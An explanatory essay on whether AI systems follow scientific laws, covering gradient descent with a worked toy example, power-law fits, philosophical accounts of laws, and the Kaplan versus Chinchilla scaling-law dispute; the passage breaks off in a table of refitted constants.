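# Whether AI systems obey universal laws, and whether research can find them without a higher-level theory

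## The question and the background it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, built from simple layers, that contains many adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs the function on examples and changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. Most image generators and the language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Over the past decade, researchers have found that certain measurements on these networks follow short equations, some of which hold for networks that differ a thousandfold in size. They disagree about whether these equations are laws like those of physics, and about whether experiments can find more of them before anyone has a general theory of what to look for.

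The people who train a network wrote its code and can record every number in it at every moment of training. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity. A large model has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, which all change together in response to data that nobody has managed to characterise simply. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a contrast with physics. A physicist has to worry that the equations may not match the material, whereas a network is its equations. Even so, theory still cannot specify in advance when a network will be reliable, and there is no dependable general test for when an input is too unlike the training data.

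A few bulk quantities behave differently. The best known is the loss, which measures how wrong a network's outputs are on average. Before the largest run in its Delphi family of language models, the Marin team published a forecast of the final loss, based on experiments that took 300 times less computation than the run. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was right to within 0.2%. The method also works on data other than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small networks trained on particle-collision data, then used it to predict the loss of five later networks, the largest of which took 113 times as much computation as any network in the fit. The average error was 0.26%. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found such formulas hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers build them from small models.

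Specific skills are much harder to infer from overall figures. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models from scratch, the largest with 8 billion adjustable numbers, at roughly $100,000 per large run. The models scored well on standard tests. Allen-Zhu then gave them the birth years of three people, told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second group was born. Most of the models did no better than guessing, which gets a third of these questions right. The largest Transformers, the standard design, reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens (word fragments) of background text surrounded the facts. Allen-Zhu tested these models before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so finished products may not share this failure. In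 an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu had found that models with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, trained on a tenth as much text, could only guess at the same sort of question. The larger runs showed that a model can do well on the standard tests and still have this weakness.

### How a network trains

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, also called weights. The smallest possible model has one of them, *w*, and computes

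output = *w* × input.

Suppose the training data is a single example with input 2 and correct output 6. A common loss is the squared error, which here is (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 36.

Gradient descent is the rule that improves *w*. It uses the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as *w* rises, which for this model is 8*w* − 24. At *w* = 0 the slope is −24, so raising *w* lowers the loss. The rule moves *w* against the slope by an amount that depends on a chosen number, the learning rate:

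new *w* = old *w* − learning rate × slope.

With a learning rate of 0.1, two steps go as follows.

| | *w* | Output | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| After step 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 |
| After step 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 |

*w* approaches 3, the value that fits the example perfectly. With a learning rate of 0.3, however, the first step overshoots to 7.2 and the loss rises from 36 to about 71. The next step increases the loss further.

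Real networks follow the same rule, or a refinement of it, with one slope for every parameter. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Each step is *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the parameters, *η* for the learning rate, *L* for the loss and ∇*L*(*θ*) for the gradient. This rule, the data, the layout of the layers and the random starting values together specify a training run almost completely.

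The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose and training doesn't change. Other hyperparameters include the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width) and the number of examples in each step (batch size). Hyperparameters make regularities harder to find, because a difference between two networks may come from their settings rather than their designs. To address this, Allen-Zhu first searched a wide range of learning rates, then trained every configuration at the best two or three.

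Generalisation means doing well on examples that were not in the training data, and the toy model shows why a low loss does not guarantee it. The pair (2, 6) fits "triple the input" and "add four" equally well, so both rules have the same loss. Given a new input of 5, the trained model returns 14.4, which is nearly right under the tripling rule (15) and badly wrong under the other (9). A network with billions of parameters can fit its data in vastly more ways, and gradient descent ends up at one of them. As Nguyen notes, bigger networks tend to generalise better, and researchers can only partly explain why. Classical statistics gave reason to expect the opposite, because bigger networks have more freedom to fit accidents in the data.

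The toy model has no internal layers, but a real network passes its input through a stack of them. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its own parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear operation to every result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The list a middle layer produces is the network's representation of the input. It is easy to print out but hard to interpret, because its thousands of entries, unlike an electron's mass and spin, come with no labels.

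A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Averaging over very many tokens is probably a large part of why the loss behaves so smoothly, but it also limits what we can learn from the loss. Allen-Zhu's 2025 paper describes one family of designs that often reaches a lower loss early in training by memorising quickly, but then does poorly at complex reasoning. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) hypothesises that no simple family of curves will fit the way all the separate skills develop. If that is right, the predictable loss is easier to reconcile with the unpredictable skills, because an average can follow a simple curve even when its components do not.

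### Power laws

Many of the equations in dispute are power laws. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, *y* = *a* × *x*^*k*, where *k* is the exponent. For example, a planet goes round the Sun in *y* = *x*^1.5 years, where *x* is its average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and 5.2^1.5 is 11.9, which is Jupiter's period in years.

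Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *y* = log *a* + *k* log *x*, the equation of a straight line with slope *k*. A power law is therefore a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and the line's slope is the exponent. The Earth is at zero on both axes. Jupiter is at log *x* = 0.716 and log *y* = 1.074 (in base 10), so the slope of the line between them is 1.074 divided by 0.716, or 1.5.

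The formulas for neural networks usually need one more term. The loss does not fall towards zero as networks grow. It levels off at a floor, and what follows the power law is the excess above the floor. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted such a formula to networks that generate driving video:

loss = 0.0596 + 0.1042 × *N*^−0.2126,

where *N* is the number of parameters in millions. The formula gives a loss of 0.0963 at 134.9 million parameters and 0.0880 at 447.3 million. (The paper lists 0.0886 for its actual model of the larger size.) To recover the exponent from those two points, first subtract the floor, which leaves 0.0367 and 0.0284. The logarithm of the excess falls by 0.111 while the logarithm of the size rises by 0.521, so the slope is about −0.21.

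With an exponent that small, the excess shrinks slowly as parameters are added. Ten times as many parameters removes about 39% of it, and halving it takes about 26 times as many.

The floor is also the weak point of the procedure, because nobody observes it directly and the fit has to estimate it along with the other parameters. If the fit had put the floor at 0.055, the same two points would have given an exponent of 0.19. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that errors in the floor and the exponent are linked, and that an uncertain exponent makes a forecast less reliable the further it extends beyond the data. A short straight stretch on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law in any case, since many smooth curves look straight over a small enough range.

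### Three questions, and two kinds of theory

The dispute over laws of AI runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Do law-like regularities exist in systems that learn? A law here means a regularity that holds over a stated range of systems, survives deliberate changes within that range, and supports predictions of new cases.
2. Can research find such laws without a higher-level theory, that is, a general account, held before the measurements, of which quantities matter and what form their laws should take?
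3. What would an explanatory theory have to account for? An explanatory theory is one from which a known law can be derived, and it may arrive long after the law.

Finding a law is different from explaining it, though the two are easy to confuse because both raise the question of whether "theory" is missing. The planetary power law was found decades before anyone could explain it. Johannes Kepler published it in 1619, working largely from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, but could not derive the exponent from anything deeper. Isaac Newton did so in 1687. For a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T* around a mass *M*, gravity supplies an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *G* is a constant of nature, and motion in a circle requires an acceleration of 4π²*r*/*T*². Setting the two equal gives *T*² = 4π²*r*³/*GM*, so *T* is proportional to *r*^1.5. The derivation also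 shows what carries over to other systems. Jupiter's moons, for example, must follow the same exponent, but with a different constant in front because they circle a different mass.

So Kepler found a law 68 years before there was an adequate theory to explain it. Simon and colleagues list laws found by Boyle, Ohm, Planck and several others that also began as empirical regularities and were explained later.

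It is much less clear whether Kepler also worked without a higher-level theory. He accepted Copernicus's view that the planets orbit the Sun, which made distance from the Sun the natural quantity to compare with a planet's orbital period. An astronomer who put the Earth at the centre would have had little reason to make that comparison. Kepler was also already convinced that the planets obeyed simple mathematical harmonies. This conviction kept him searching for two decades, though it had earlier led him to a mistaken scheme of orbits nested inside regular solids. He therefore had a partial higher-level theory, which identified the quantities to compare and led him to expect a simple relation between them, but he had to find the exponent by trial.

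The same split applies to neural networks. The complaint that nobody can say why the driving-video exponent is 0.21 and not 0.4 is about explanatory theory, and it has no direct bearing on whether experimenters can find more such laws. The worry about finding them is that most bulk measurements on networks, as Simon and colleagues concede, obey no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Without a theory to suggest that quantity, researchers have to find it through luck, habit or a lot of trial and error.

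Researchers hold roughly three positions on these questions. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory of training is already emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. Others think experiments are enough for now. Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, compares the field to astronomy in Tycho Brahe's time, with too few phenomena recorded to talk yet of a theory like Newton's. Allen-Zhu's controlled experiments on small artificial tasks also fit this second position, and the abstract of the ICML tutorial *Physics of Language Models* gives the aim of such work as "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models). The first two positions differ mostly on timing and the order of work, since Liu expects theory to follow once the phenomena have been recorded, and Simon and colleagues urge theorists to run experiments constantly.

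The remaining position is that no compact theory exists. Nguyen raises the possibility that the computations in a trained network have no succinct description a person could follow, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram and the vision scientist David Marr have voiced related doubts. Liu thinks the physics of AI should be technically easier than physics because its "fundamental particles" are fully known, but admits in *What's the difference* (2026) to having no clue yet how to find explanations of large-scale behaviour that are both simple and useful.

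## What makes a regularity a law

The definition of a law used so far requires a regularity to hold only over a stated range of systems. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science used a stricter definition, which anyone who hears the phrase "universal laws of all LLMs" may well have in mind.

### The strict notion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), philosophers used to take for granted that laws of nature are true, universal and logically contingent, and that they support counterfactual claims. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, was a model case. It covers every body everywhere, so a single exception would refute it. It is contingent because pure mathematics cannot establish it. It supports counterfactuals because it gives the acceleration a ball would have had if someone had pushed it twice as hard.

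Support for counterfactuals is what separates laws from accidents. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* discusses, is a pair of sentences:

- No sphere of gold is a mile or more across.
- No sphere of uranium is a mile or more across.

Both generalisations are presumably true of the whole universe. But a mass of uranium that large would start a runaway nuclear reaction long before anyone finished assembling it, whereas the only obstacle to the gold sphere is a shortage of gold. Galileo's law of free fall (9.8 metres per second squared, on Earth) mentions a particular place and the gold sentence does not, so reference to particular places or things does not distinguish accidental generalisations from laws.

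Philosophers still disagree about what makes the difference. David Lewis considered all the true systems of axioms and their consequences, and held that the laws are the generalisations in whichever system best balances simplicity and informativeness. The uranium sentence plausibly follows from quantum theory plus some facts about uranium. The gold sentence would have to be added as another axiom, making the system less simple and barely more informative. David Armstrong held instead that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties. Lewis replied that calling a relation "necessitation" doesn't make it necessitate anything.

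Lewis's account has its own weakness, because it can count a historical accident as a law. For example, the planets all orbit in nearly the same plane. Adding that fact to a system of axioms would make the system much more informative and only slightly more complex, yet the fact seems to result from how the solar system formed rather than from a law. Similarly, most large language models are Transformers that developers trained with similar methods on overlapping text, so some of the regularities they share could result from that common history.

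### Why most sciences fall short of it

Hardly any regularity outside physics passes the strict test. For example, higher demand raises the price of petrol, unless the government has fixed the price. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, explained why such exceptions are normal in every science except basic physics. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. The law covers payments made with strings of shells, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing interesting in common as physical events.

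Suppose an economic law has the form "*S*₁ brings about *S*₂", and *S*₁ can take different physical forms. Under physical laws, most of these forms bring about some physical form of *S*₂. If one doesn't, it is an exception to the economic law, although no physical law has failed. An economist could get rid of the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind of thing, but would then have no generalisation about money left. Fodor thought the exceptions were worth accepting.

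Fodor expected the same in psychology, because different nervous systems, or machines with no nervous system, might share a psychology. Similarly, two neural networks that start training from different random values end up with different parameters but can still behave much alike. If there are laws about their behaviour, Fodor's argument gives reason to expect exceptions that only the parameters can explain.

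People usually write a law with exceptions by adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), but this clause can make the law empty. For example, a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if someone is hammering on its ends. If the clause covers every possible interference without naming any, the law is compatible with any change in the bar's length.

One proposed remedy is to accept a hedged law as long as some independent factor explains each failure. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, found that this test accepts absurd laws. "Other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" passes, because whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why. They concluded that nobody has an acceptable account of how to keep such laws from being trivial. Claims about networks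 that hold only "given good hyperparameters" are likewise untestable unless there is a way to check the hyperparameters other than by whether the network fits the predicted curve.

Beatty (1995) objected to laws in biology, arguing in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different. For example, under Mendel's first law, half of an organism's sex cells carry one member of each pair of genes and half carry the other. But genes influence that ratio, and in many species some pairs break the rule. Selection presumably made the 50:50 split common and could make it rare again. Beatty also made the stronger claim that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because mutations arise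 at random and there is often more than one good solution to a problem. The same objection applies to network designs, which also have a history.

Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, disagrees with Beatty and maintains that biology has statistical laws, notably in evolutionary theory. *Laws of biological design* offers a counterexample from virology. The shell of a spherical virus consists of 60*T* protein subunits, where *T* = *h*² + *hk* + *k*² for whole numbers *h* and *k*. The smallest values of *T* are 1, 3, 4 and 7, so shells can have 60, 180, 240 or 420 subunits, but not 120. The paper argues that evolution need not have produced spherical viruses, but any that exist must obey the rule. However, the rule follows mostly from geometry, which puts it close to the mathematical generalisations that Beatty set aside. It also has exceptions, since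 polyomaviruses have 360 subunits.

Robert Cummins questioned whether psychologists should be looking for laws at all. In a 2000 essay, *"How Does It Work?" Versus "What Are the Laws?"*, he pointed out that they usually call their law-like findings "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching a speaker's lips form "ga" tend to report hearing "da". The finding is reliable, but it describes what people hear without explaining why, so it still needs an explanation. Cummins thought that psychologists explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how these fit together. Much of what researchers know about language models consists of effects in this sense, including Allen-Zhu's finding that models with good test scores can fail to match people by birth year.

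Nancy Cartwright extended this doubt to physics. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as *Gmm*′/*r*². For two electrons, this is nowhere near the total force, because their electric repulsion is about 4 × 10⁴² times as strong as their gravity. Adding "if no other forces act" makes the law true, but then it applies almost nowhere. Cartwright wrote of such laws, "Rendered as descriptions of fact, they are false" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She held that regular behaviour appears only where a few components have been arranged and shielded from interference, usually by people, as in a laboratory, but occasionally naturally, as in the solar system. In her view, the components' capacities, such as the capacity of masses to attract each other, are what carry over to messier settings.

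Earman and Roberts reply that the law of gravitation describes only the gravitational part of the force, and that the equations of fundamental theories, such as Einstein's for gravity, have no hidden provisos. Cartwright denies that the gravitational part exists as a separate force. Her account of laws suits machine learning even if she is wrong about physics. A controlled set of training runs is about as well shielded from interference as any arrangement in science, and its results may not carry over to less controlled conditions.

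### Laws by degree

If so little passes the strict test, the test isn't much use for sorting good generalisations from bad ones. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, proposed asking which changes a generalisation continues to hold under. His central notion is the intervention, an idealised experiment for finding out whether *X* affects *Y*. An intervention changes *X* in a way that can affect *Y* only through *X* and is uncorrelated with the other causes of *Y*. A generalisation is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates.

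The needle of a barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If someone repeatedly fixes the needle at random positions, the correlation with storms disappears. A chart of published language models' test scores against their size has the same problem, because larger models have often also been newer, with better data and training methods. Training a series of models that differ only in size comes much closer to intervening on size. Even then, the experimenter has to decide whether to keep the learning rate fixed or tune it at each size, and the two choices can give different curves.

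Invariance has a threshold, and above it comes in degrees. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" falls below the threshold, because putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. The relation between a car's accelerator pedal and its top speed, an example that Woodward takes from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, is above the threshold but fragile. It holds as the driver varies the pressure on a flat, dry road, and fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic cleans the spark plugs. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, is much sturdier. Sturdier still is van der Waals's equation, which for one mole of gas is

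(*P* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = *RT*,

where *a* allows for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the space they take up. It works wherever the ideal gas law works, and also in some dense gases where the ideal gas law breaks down.

For most pairs of generalisations, neither holds under all the changes that the other does. Woodward therefore compares them by the kinds of change that matter in their field. Economists, for instance, care about changes in what people know. The Phillips curve recorded a trade-off, observed over a century, in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Robert Lucas argued that a government could not exploit this trade-off for long, because workers and employers would come to expect the inflation and the curve would shift.

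The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a relation can meet Woodward's threshold for invariance by holding at just two values that interventions produce. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this is too weak to exclude accidental regularities. Woodward reserves the word "law" mainly for physics and chemistry, and calls the rest invariant generalisations. Using the word more freely does little harm if the writer also states the range over which the relation holds.

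Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, also replaced the yes-or-no question with scales, in answer to Beatty. The philosopher Elliott Sober had suggested that a contingent rule, "if *P* then *Q*", becomes a non-contingent law once the historical conditions *I* that produced it are added: "if *I*, then if *P* then *Q*". Mitchell replied that this hides interesting differences between the conditions. Fourier's law of heat conduction depends on the universe not being all at one temperature. That condition was arguably in place within three minutes of the Big Bang and is extremely unlikely to change. The conditions behind Mendel's law are many and unstable, and small differences in them could lead to a very different rule.

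Mendel's law and Fourier's law are both contingent, but they differ in how stable their conditions are. Mitchell would also rate a generalisation by how strongly its conditions determine the outcome, and by practical virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and manageability. A regularity that depends on how networks are currently trained is probably closer to Mendel's law than to Fourier's.

### Theorems, fits, trends and qualitative laws

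AI researchers use the word "law" for at least four kinds of thing, and evidence for or against one kind is often irrelevant to another.

Some laws are theorems. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. Suppose a network with *p* parameters is trained on *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers, and the labels contain some noise. If the network fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

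Fitting *n* data points with *d* dimensions each can take as few as about *n* parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, *nd* is about 47 million, though the practical figure may be lower because real images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution and that the parameters are not enormous. Given those assumptions, no experiment could refute the result, so it isn't a law of nature in the strict sense. Experiments can test whether real data and real networks come close enough to the assumptions. The theorem sets only a lower limit, so a network with enough parameters may still fit the data jaggedly.

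Fitted formulas, such as the one for driving-video networks, come instead from measurements, and nothing guarantees that they hold. Scaling laws are the most important family. They relate quantities that people can set, such as the number of parameters, so experimenters can test how invariant the laws are.

A trend describes how a quantity changes over time. Trends can be very regular, but they do poorly by Woodward's standard because nobody can intervene on the date. The date stands in for whatever else is changing, such as budgets, inventions and the number of people working on the problem, and we can't tell from a trend what would happen if someone changed one of those.

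The last kind has no numbers. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon pointed out that some of the greatest results in science are short, vague statements about what a system consists of, which they called laws of qualitative structure. Examples include the doctrine in biology that cells are the building blocks of all organisms, and plate tectonics in geology. Many diseases have nothing to do with germs, but doctors still learned from the germ theory of disease what kind of cause to look for.

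Newell and Simon proposed a law of this sort for intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as one containing physical patterns (symbols) that combine into larger structures (expressions), along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. Expressions can also designate processes, which the system can then carry out. An ordinary programmable computer is a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon hypothesised that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. On their view, every generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and any sufficiently large physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent.

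The most capable AI systems are now learned neural networks, and the two halves of the hypothesis have fared differently. Sufficiency seems to hold, but trivially, because neural networks run on digital computers, so a symbol system can do whatever a network can do. Newell and Simon stressed that their hypothesis was a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, beyond the general point about universal computers.

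On that reading, the necessity claim looks doubtful. Nobody put expressions or rules for manipulating them into these networks, whose internal representations are long lists of numbers. A defender can still appeal to the words "on analysis", since someone may yet find symbol structures inside trained networks. Language models also do read and write expressions, including programs that they can have a computer run. But if that is enough to save the hypothesis, the hypothesis rules out very little. Learning from data has proved a better way to build intelligent machines than following the hypothesis, but whether trained networks contain symbol structures remains open, partly because the definition is so broad.

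The word "necessary" also made the hypothesis easier to refute than the germ theory, since one clear counterexample would be enough. Newell and Simon wrote that the hypothesis could be false and that only empirical evidence could settle the matter.

### Five questions for a candidate law

The philosophical accounts don't agree on a definition, but between them they suggest what to ask about any proposed law:

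1. Over which systems does it hold?
2. Does it survive interventions?
3. Is only its form general, or are its constants general too?
4. Has it predicted a case that nobody used in fitting it?
5. Can anyone derive it from something more basic?

Hooke's law does well on these criteria. It gives the force a stretched spring exerts as *F* = −*kx*, where *x* is the extension and *k* is the stiffness. It holds for springs and many other elastic solids, as long as the stretch is small. It also holds under interventions, since hanging different weights on a spring changes the extension in proportion. The form of the equation is general, but each spring has its own *k*. Woodward uses the law to distinguish scope from invariance. An equation with one particular value of *k* may describe very few springs, yet be highly invariant for those it does describe. The law also correctly predicts that if 2 newtons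 stretch a spring by 1 centimetre, 4 newtons will stretch it by 2.

Hooke's law also follows from the spring's stored energy, *U*. A spring at rest sits at a minimum of *U*, where the slope is zero. Near the minimum, *U*(*x*) is therefore approximately *U*(0) + ½*kx*² + *cx*³, where *k* is the curvature of *U* at the minimum and *c* is another constant. The force is minus the slope of the energy, −*kx* − 3*cx*². When *x* is small, the second term is negligible and Hooke's law remains.

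This explains why such different materials share the form, since almost any smooth energy curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. It also explains why the law fails for large stretches, where the neglected terms matter. Engineers can also calculate the constant. For a coil spring, *k* is proportional to the fourth power of the wire's thickness, so doubling the thickness makes the spring 16 times as stiff if the material, coil diameter and number of turns stay the same.

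Moore's law is a trend. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and forecast about 65,000 by 1975. Chips came close, and in 1975 he forecast a slower pace of doubling every two years. That forecast held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and 25 doublings over the next 50 years would give about 77 billion. Apple's largest chip of 2021 had 57 billion.

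So Moore's law passes the test of prediction, and on more years of data than most fitted formulas in AI have had. It does much worse on the other questions. It covers a single industry, and its constant changed within ten years. Nobody has derived the two-year doubling from the physics of silicon, and nobody could from physics alone, because the rate also depended on how much companies chose to spend. For years chip makers planned their research around roadmaps that targeted continued doubling, so the forecast helped cause the trend it described. If they had halved their research budgets in 1990, nobody could have used Moore's law to predict how many transistors a chip would have in 2000.

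## Scaling laws and how well they hold

Scaling laws have a stronger claim to be laws than most of what researchers have measured in neural networks, partly because researchers can test them by intervention.

### The first measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how a network's error falls as its training set grows. They trained leading designs for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of the data. For each portion, they searched for the network size that did best on held-out examples.

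In all four fields the error followed a power law. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents were closer to zero and differed by field: −0.066 for next-word prediction, about −0.13 for translation, and about −0.3 for speech and images. Doubling the data cuts the next-word loss by about 4% and the image-classification error by about 19%. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the older theoretical bounds on error were loose or uninformative, and that work on explaining the power laws followed the measurements.

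A better design usually moved the line down without changing its slope. Two quite different kinds of network had almost the same exponent on next-word prediction. For models that predict the next character, changing the optimiser (the version of gradient descent) lowered the loss by about 5% but only raised the exponent from 0.094 to 0.095. The exponent depended, however, on what counted as an error. For the same image classifiers, it was 0.31 when the top guess had to be right and 0.49 when the right answer only had to be among the top five.

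Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of Transformers changes with network size, data and computation. The loss fell as a power law in each, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for computation, as long as the other quantities were not limiting performance. The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and the computation varied by a factor of about 100 million.

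Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The network's shape mattered surprisingly little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues did not include a minimum loss in their formulas, though they noted the loss must eventually level off.

### The 2022 formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

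loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, *A*/*N*^*α*, is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network that has only *N* parameters. The data term, *B*/*D*^*β*, is the further loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

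Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group built to test its results, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

- size term: 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.083
- data term: 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Doubling the parameters alone divides the size term by 2^0.34, or 1.27, reducing it to 0.066. The loss falls by less than 1%, and the next doubling reduces it by even less. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would only reach a loss of 1.85. Kaplan's 5% reduction per doubling applies when data is plentiful, and it comes from a formula with no minimum loss above zero.

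The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and training tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or roughly 6*ND* in total, so a network with 1% more parameters must be trained on 1% fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by about *α*% and raises the data term by about *β*%. The two effects cancel at the best split, where *α* × size term = *β* × data term. The best *N* therefore grows as the computation to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*), which is one half if the two exponents are equal.

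The best network size for a given amount of computation grows as a power of that computation. Kaplan's group estimated the power at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With 100 times the computation, Kaplan's estimate implies a network 29 times as large and 3.5 times the data, while Hoffmann's estimates imply roughly 10 times as much of each.

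Hoffmann and colleagues tested the formula by training Chinchilla, which used about as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, the smaller model. Chinchilla did better on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on a broad set of exam questions. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that these were their only two comparable runs at that scale.

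### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann's group suspected that Kaplan's group had mishandled the way the learning rate falls during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one thing at a time, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They started from an exponent of 0.88 for the best network size, which Kaplan's group had measured and then adjusted to 0.73 to account for inefficient batch sizes. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows.

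| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser settings for each size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's warmup was so long that small networks needed extra tokens to get through it. This made small compute budgets appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. Learning rate decay, the suspected cause of the discrepancy, turned out to matter little, and the final set-up matches Hoffmann's result without it.

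Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group had left out the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large network but can be most of a small one. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's formula in terms of Kaplan's count and simulated networks of the sizes Kaplan had used. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which estimates of the constants they used. They also showed that, with Kaplan's count, the best size follows a power law in computation only approximately, and only over a limited range.

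Kaplan's group had a good reason to leave the embeddings out, because networks of different depths then fell on a single line. But that choice also contributed to the worse advice, which suggests that looking for the tidiest curve may not be a reliable way to find the right variables.

Some errors in counting parameters are harmless. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under each reading, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. If every count is wrong by the same factor, only *A* changes and the exponent stays the same. Adding the same number to every count bends the line, because it changes the counts of small networks by a larger proportion. When they shifted all the counts by up to 40 million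 parameters in either direction, *α* ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out embeddings is closer to this second kind of error.

### The constants were wrong

Hoffmann's third method, fitting the formula directly, gave results that differed from those of the other two by more than its very small reported uncertainty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. The last three rows show each set of constants applied to Chinchilla.

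| | Hoffmann, as published | Besiroglu (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| *α* | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.4 (1293.2) |
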